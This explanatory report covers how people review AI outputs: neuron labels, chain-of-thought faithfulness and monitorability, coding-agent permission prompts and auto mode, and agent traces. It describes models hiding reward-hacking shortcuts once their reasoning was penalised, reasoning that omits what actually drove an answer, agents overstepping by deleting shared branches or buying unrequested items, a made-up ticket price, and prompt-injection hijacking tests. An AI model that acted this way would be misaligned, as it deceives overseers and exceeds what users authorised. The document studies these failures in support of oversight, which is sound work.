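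In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that networks mix unrelated concepts much less than researchers had believed. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of them have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools and studied an older model. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

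Other teams reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

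Showing neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features could remove one source of error from a display, because neurons are part of the model itself, while a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that only approximates it. Neurons still need labels, though, and the labels can be incomplete. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that pushes the model towards the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not include the name.

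Labels for neurons are getting better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the test compared passages that the neuron responds to with random text, which is easier to distinguish from them than text on a closely related subject would be. In a reviewer's work, closely related text would cause the false alarms.

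There may also be too many neurons for anyone to read. A reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to about 286,000 in the largest. With so many, software has to select which neurons a reviewer sees, and it could leave out the one that mattered. These counts do not contradict the estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job, which the reply did not test.

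Like coefficients and heat maps, neurons may be more useful for testing a model before use than for reviewing single decisions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training examples. This method did better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had learned in further training.

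## Written reasoning shown to the reviewer

A reviewer can read a model's written reasoning immediately, whereas she can't interpret a neuron until someone has labelled it. Many language models now work through a problem in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the loan officer's package, the chain of thought might read: "The applicant has no regular income. The bank's rules treat this as a high risk, so the bank should refuse the loan."

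This text could help her find a mistake, as written working helps a teacher marking an exam. It could also tell her what caused the answer. It can do either without the other. Those statements may be exactly how the system arrived at the refusal, yet they don't reveal the severance money. A chatbot might guess the answer to a sum and then write out a correct derivation, which anyone can use to check the sum even though it didn't cause the answer.

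### Planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people find errors in reasoning presented in different formats. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes, and each person worked on school arithmetic, logic puzzles, or questions that combine facts from several passages. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly in six formats, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of the solutions. In the error-finding task, participants read all six solutions to one problem and said which step, if any, was wrong in each.

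| Format | People who found it most helpful | Flawed solutions noticed | Wrong step found | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan first, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
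| Sub-questions answered in order | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

When participants noticed an error and said where it was, they identified the correct step 95.5% of the time with plain text and 57.1% with the plan-first format, which got the most votes. Across all flawed solutions, they located the error 88% of the time with plain text and 50% with plan-first. They raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions with plain text and 19.2% with plan-first.

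To approve or reject an answer, however, a reviewer mainly has to notice that something is wrong, and participants noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well participants told flawed solutions from sound ones, was about 2.8 for plain text and about 2.6 for plan-first, so the two formats were almost equally good for this. Plain text was better for locating the error, which matters more if the reviewer has to correct the work or explain why she rejected it.

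Even that advantage rests on little data. The difference in false alarms is five versus two, which could easily be chance. The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from only six planted errors per format in arithmetic and logic. The researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, sub-questions and templates, so the mix of problems was not the same across the six formats. The plan-first errors may also have been harder to recognise. None of the 12 people who found the wrong step in that format correctly classified the error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text.

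Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them less well, but the preference was only 13 people to 11. When asked which format made wrong steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain text and six chose plan-first, so participants had a fair idea of what had helped them.

Reviewers doing real work would probably notice a smaller share of errors than the participants did. Participants knew they were looking for errors, about half the solutions in most formats contained one, and anyone unsure about a step could compare it with five other solutions to the same problem. A reviewer usually gets only one answer, which is usually right.

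### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases and edited it in others to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Each worker saw only one case, so nobody could compare versions.

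| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People who caught the error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, about the same as people who read reasoning with no error. A reviewer's low trust may therefore mean that she has found an error, but her ordinary level of trust is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

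A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the page, but to notice an omission, the reader has to think of what is missing. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they were not really making a mistake. Omissions still matter in practice, because they were the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models.

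An AI checker also had difficulty finding the omissions. It caught 31% of them when the researchers asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. With both prompts, it wrongly flagged 20% of the intact reasoning. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but the checker then wrongly flagged half of the intact reasoning.

The wording also affected how often people reported errors. They did so in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", and in 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". Their trust ratings hardly changed. An organisation could therefore remove unsupported expressions of certainty before a reviewer sees the text, although words that reflect a real difference in confidence are worth keeping.

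These results are a reason to show the input beside the reasoning. Suppose the pension notice is in the customer's file, but the system's reasoning doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the reasoning could be true, and an officer who read only the reasoning would have to guess that something was missing. If she also had the file open, she could look for facts missing from the reasoning.

### Reasoning that is too long to read

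The solutions in Lim and colleagues' experiment averaged about four steps. Real chains of thought can run to a hundred or more, and they often include approaches that are abandoned and later resumed. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users online after they had read an example chain of thought that contained errors. Several complained that it was too long, had no summary, or made it hard to trace a conclusion back to its premises. Some checked statements by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

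In one case from the same paper, a model had to find out how many times a particular baseball player had batted in 1977. It first gave some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". In later steps it treated the same statistics as established facts, although it had found no new evidence for them. A reviewer who skipped to the end would not have seen that the model had been unsure.

ReasonDiag is a tool that draws a map of an AI's written reasoning and marks suspicious steps. In a test on 13 chains of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, its automatic checker caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. In interviews, 16 people who had tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. These ratings are weak evidence that the tool helped them find more errors.

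Length is less of a problem for automated monitors, which are programs that read a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that they typically do better with longer chains of reasoning. Software could read everything and pass a few steps to the reviewer, but with a checker like ReasonDiag's, about seven in ten of those steps would be false alarms. Many commercial chatbots already summarise their reasoning or hide parts of it, so a reviewer may never see the full text.

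### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. Nobody can establish it by reading the explanation, because an unfaithful explanation can be fluent, relevant and true. The usual test is to plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

A bank could run this test on its loan system. It would take 200 applications that the system approves and add a note to each file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the system then refuses 40 of them, the note probably caused most of those refusals. The bank could run the unchanged files again to see how many decisions vary by chance. It would then read the reasoning for the 40 refusals. If ten mention the note and the other 30 give only reasons such as irregular spending, the disclosure rate is 25%.

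The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions together with something that should not have affected the answer. In one version the user suggested an option, and in another the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). These additions reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The written reasoning rarely mentioned them and gave other reasons for the wrong option.

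Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a similar test on two newer models that, unlike the earlier ones, were trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, a reviewer reading the reasoning would have seen no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

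These percentages don't apply to every task. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, because it only has to pick the suggested option. But if a model can't complete a long calculation without writing out intermediate results, at least some of the actual calculation has to appear in the text. The test also covers only the influence that someone thought to plant, so reasoning that mentions the branch manager's note could still leave out the customer's nationality.

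### Work that a model never writes down

Long calculations offer less protection as models become able to do more without writing. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also increased this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

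A later post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence linking better text prediction to reasoning that is harder to monitor. If the link holds, ordinary progress can cause the problem without anyone training a model to hide anything. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

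When a model doesn't write out its work, a reviewer who could have spotted a wrong step has to notice a missing one instead. Suppose a weaker model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adding them to get 398. The reviewer can see that the second product should be 68. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but if it wrote only "17 × 24 = 398", the reviewer would have to do the multiplication herself. If the decision isn't arithmetic, she may not notice that a step is missing, and many participants in Park and colleagues' study didn't.

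### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can sometimes score highly without doing the task, for instance by changing a software test so that faulty code passes. Developers penalise such shortcuts. If the penalty depends partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

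Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

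If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

This run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and at the end the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts. But in a comparable Google run, where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A company that buys an AI system can't tell from the reasoning it receives whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of that text, but it could ask the developer.

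Training might also reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. This is encouraging for automated monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, "The applicant has no regular income" is a good predictor of a refusal even if the branch manager's note caused the refusal.

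### When unfaithful reasoning is still useful

A reviewer can sometimes do without faithful reasoning. Lim and colleagues don't assume that the text records how the model reached its answer, and ask only whether it helps people evaluate that answer. If a chatbot writes that repaying €12,000 over 48 months without interest costs €250 a month, the loan officer can check the division herself, however the chatbot got the figure. The highlighted paths in the maze study would have been just as useful if software had drawn them after choosing an exit at random, because anyone could see whether a path crossed a wall.

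This defence holds when the reviewer can check each step against the input and the steps together settle the answer. Many decisions that need approval fail the second condition. A system might refuse a customer a loan on the grounds that his spending is irregular and he changed jobs last year. A loan officer can confirm both facts from the account history, but they do not settle whether the bank should lend to him, and the system may approve other customers with the same history. If the real cause was his nationality, the refusal would be discriminatory even though the officer could confirm every sentence of the reasoning. The bank would be more likely to detect this by changing the nationality in many files and running them again, which is a version of the hint test.

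Checking also takes more effort as the number of steps grows. In the law-question experiment, the arguments, which the AI had not written, were hard to check and misled people when the AI was wrong.

A package that includes written reasoning should make that reasoning easy to check, for example by linking each statement to the passage in the file that supports it. "Arguments for refusing" is a better heading than "Why the system refused", because the text may not describe what actually caused the refusal.

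If the steps can't be checked, leaving the reasoning out may be safer. Lim and colleagues asked participants whether they would verify an answer before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). The direct answer averaged 1.84, and the five other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. People may not act on these stated intentions at work, but the results suggest that merely seeing some reasoning makes a reviewer less inclined to check the answer.

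## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A loan officer or radiologist usually reviews one finished decision at a time, but someone using an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, may have to approve each step during the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, worked this way by default until August 2026. After a developer asked it to fix a bug and turned to other work, it would stop every so often to ask permission to edit a file or run a command.

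A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes or no, stop further questions about similar commands, or switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions for her. The prompt doesn't list the files the command will change or show whether she could undo it.

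### What 1,053 testers stopped

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers on 14 August 2026. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment that compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

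Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used auto mode and also had a person answer every prompt, with either able to stop a command, together they would stop 943 of these commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone would stop 89.0%. The person would have to answer every prompt in about 175 sessions to stop one dangerous command that auto mode missed, even though every session contained a dangerous command.

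A human reviewer adds so little to auto mode partly because people and auto mode tend to miss the same commands. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If testers' rejections had been unrelated to auto mode's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

If the person instead has the final say on the commands auto mode blocks, she could make the system much less safe. A reviewer who approved the same commands as the testers would let 800 of the 937 blocked commands run. A warning that auto mode had blocked the command would presumably make her more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

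### Fatigue explains only some of the misses

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may include more careless testers.

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so eliminating fatigue would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Testers may not have understood the commands, may not have expected anything dangerous, or may not have cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs.

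In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all the commands are probably safe. The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

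Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. These were different people from Anthropic's testers, but a group that really paid this much attention to dangerous requests should have stopped far more of them than the 13.6% the testers did.

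Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably review its permission prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Warning developers about the dangers may therefore do little to make them read the prompts.

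### Are plans easier to judge than commands?

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The rejection rate depends on how many proposals are unwanted as well as on how well users judge them, so this difference alone doesn't show that users judge plans better. If users rejected 75% of unwanted proposals and 1% of wanted ones for both plans and permission requests, they would reject 39% of plans if about half were unwanted, and 3% of permission requests if about 3% were unwanted.

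Plans are probably unwanted more often than commands. When the agent writes a plan, it may have little more than the user's first request to go on, and the user may reject the plan just to add a requirement. By the time the agent asks to run a command, the user has usually accepted its general approach.

Plans may also be easier to judge. They are in ordinary language, so a developer can compare them with her request, and she sees them before she turns to other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative material that agents present for approval, and single-line commands as the least. Even a short command can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To test whether people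 judge plans better, researchers could plant faults in plans, as Anthropic's study did with commands, and count how many faults people catch.

An agent can follow a good plan and still run a bad command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on his own computer. A plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

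### When the same command is safe or harmful

Whether a command does harm often depends on facts that its text doesn't contain.

| What the command does | Harmless if | Harmful if |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads code to a repository, where a project keeps its files and their history | Only the team can read the repository | The repository is public and the code is confidential |
| Discards changes since the last saved version (`git reset --hard`) | There are no such changes | The changes include a day's unsaved work |
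| Cancels a job on a shared computer | The job belongs to the user | The job belongs to a colleague |

A developer can understand the command `git reset --hard` and still not know whether it will destroy anything. Permission can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue a refund until someone revokes its authority to do so.

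Anthropic improved auto mode mainly by supplying facts of this kind. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had tested it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the check rules for handling data and more context, including whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic may also have made other changes, so the added context may not account for the whole improvement.

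In the version Anthropic described in March, the check received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or its descriptions of the commands. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not use them to get a command approved. When engineers put the agent's messages and the results of its earlier commands back in, the check performed worse on real cases where an agent had overstepped. The prompt for human reviewers does show a description, such as "Run the test suite", next to the command.

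These tests concerned an automated check, so they don't show that the same facts would help a person. They probably would, because the person would spend less time checking. A developer can find out for herself whether she has unsaved work, but at 20 seconds for each of 100 prompts, this would take more than half an hour. Software could put the answer in the prompt. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how.

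The developer also knows what she meant, which is information the check lacks. The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists unclear authorisation as one source of such errors, alongside poor judgement and too little information about what a command will affect.

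### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little at stake and little private knowledge of what the task required. Developers working on their own projects might catch more dangerous commands. The test commands were also obviously dangerous, and both people and auto mode might do worse with subtler ones.

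The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the missing figures probably don't reverse the result. If the testers wrongly rejected only one safe command in 1,000, auto mode would have to block about 22% of safe commands before its d′, a measure of how well it tells safe commands from dangerous ones, fell to the testers' level. The March version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, though that was a different test.

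The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show which mode had the higher rate across all sessions. For example, if both modes had the same total number of sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

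In a post on the announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve actions every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The announcement also reported that all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through malicious instructions in material it read failed against auto mode, a result Willison wanted independently confirmed. Later that month, wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* a small test in which most such attempts succeeded.

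Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. A developer who reviews two important changes a week to a system she knows well is better placed to catch errors than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt. The experiment did not include anyone like her, so we don't know how many errors she would catch.

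### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

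Some participants decided whether to approve or reject each action. Others decided only on actions that an AI model passed to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
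| The model, which passes some actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user, through rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules gave the least protection, although the difference from the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves when prompted. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about, while only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", even though "never" would have blocked nothing that the tasks needed. Participants said they felt in control under all three designs.

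The categories were broad, and more specific rules might work better, such as one that allows messages to one colleague but requires approval for anyone else. The money and data were also imaginary.

The results for the model bear on whether a person should have the final say over an automated check. The model held all seven unrequested actions for the user's approval, along with three that the tasks required. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since calling the airport to confirm a flight does little harm.

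In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts may have helped by describing each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. But the rate may also have been higher because unrequested actions were much more common and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

### How approving can weaken the approver

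Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue in a single session. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because unused skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what users want.

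Anthropic's experiment supports only the short-term part of this argument. It recorded a decline within a session, but did not follow anyone for months or test whether training on approvals changed the agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that agents require much more attention, because the user has to authorise actions as the work proceeds, whereas a search engine only returns results to evaluate. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that people need attention and skill to use them, and that using agents wears down both.

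Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for fewer approvals, grouping related actions into one review, and giving reviewers breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers still catch them. A company could use this method to measure how well its developers protect their own code, which Anthropic's study could not do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

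## Records of an agent's work: finding errors before accepting the result

A reviewer who doesn't want to approve each of an agent's commands can let it finish and then check the result. Many agents support this by keeping a trace, which is a record of their plans, actions and results. The reviewer then has to find any mistake before accepting the answer.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors in an agent's work before accepting the result. It uses Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and runs code. The agent's trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents, so they were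 probably better prepared than most users.

### Ten wrong answers about aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. Ten of the 12 attempts that participants completed ended with a wrong answer.

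The agent's most common mistake, made in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. If the estimate for the five-year-old were $5 too low, the cost of day tickets over four visits would be $20 too low, and so would the saving, even though all the arithmetic in the trace was correct.

The agent also made choices that the participants had left open. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers didn't count such choices as errors unless a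 participant had asked for something else. A reviewer still needs to know about them, because the price she needs depends on where she lives and when she plans to visit.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after working on something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. The trace could also be wrong. In another task, it recorded three items going into a restaurant order, and the participant believed it, but the order in the browser contained only two.

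### A flowchart, a cited summary and a list of assumptions

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays to go with the full trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A cited summary described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

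Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged answers that the agent had already produced. They could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as correct.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
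| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Returns to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Participants were most accurate with the list on both wrong and right answers, so it did not simply make them more suspicious. But each display came with its own three tasks, and the tasks for the list may have been easier. The gap between the list and the flowchart is only six judgements, which could be due to chance. Participants also spent longer with the list and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra checking may have helped more than the list itself.

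Participants' written reasons help explain why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". In the aquarium task, most people would plan to find the pass prices and the ticket prices, multiply the ticket prices by four, and subtract. The agent's plan is the same, so it gives them no reason to doubt the answer. The mistake is inside one step, and a box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found a price or made one up. A list of assumptions, by contrast, can state that the youth price is an estimate.

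Seeing the process still helped participants find steps the agent had left out. In a task that depended on reviews by parents, one participant rejected the answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Some participants also found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent found them. A reviewer may therefore need both the sequence of steps, to judge the method, and the assumptions, to judge what went into it.

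The displays could show little about places the agent had not looked. One participant complained that citations direct the reviewer to the pages the agent used, when other websites might give a different answer.

### The improved interface raised confidence more than accuracy

The third study tested an interface that combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Reviewers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers were wrong. The agent used GPT-5, and participants could search the web themselves.

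The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds with the original display and 230 with the new one. The difference before rounding, −41.2 seconds, divided by the standard deviation of 61.7 is −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

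| | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new interface did better overall only because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the original. There was therefore no sign that it helped people catch more errors, though a study this small could easily miss a real improvement.

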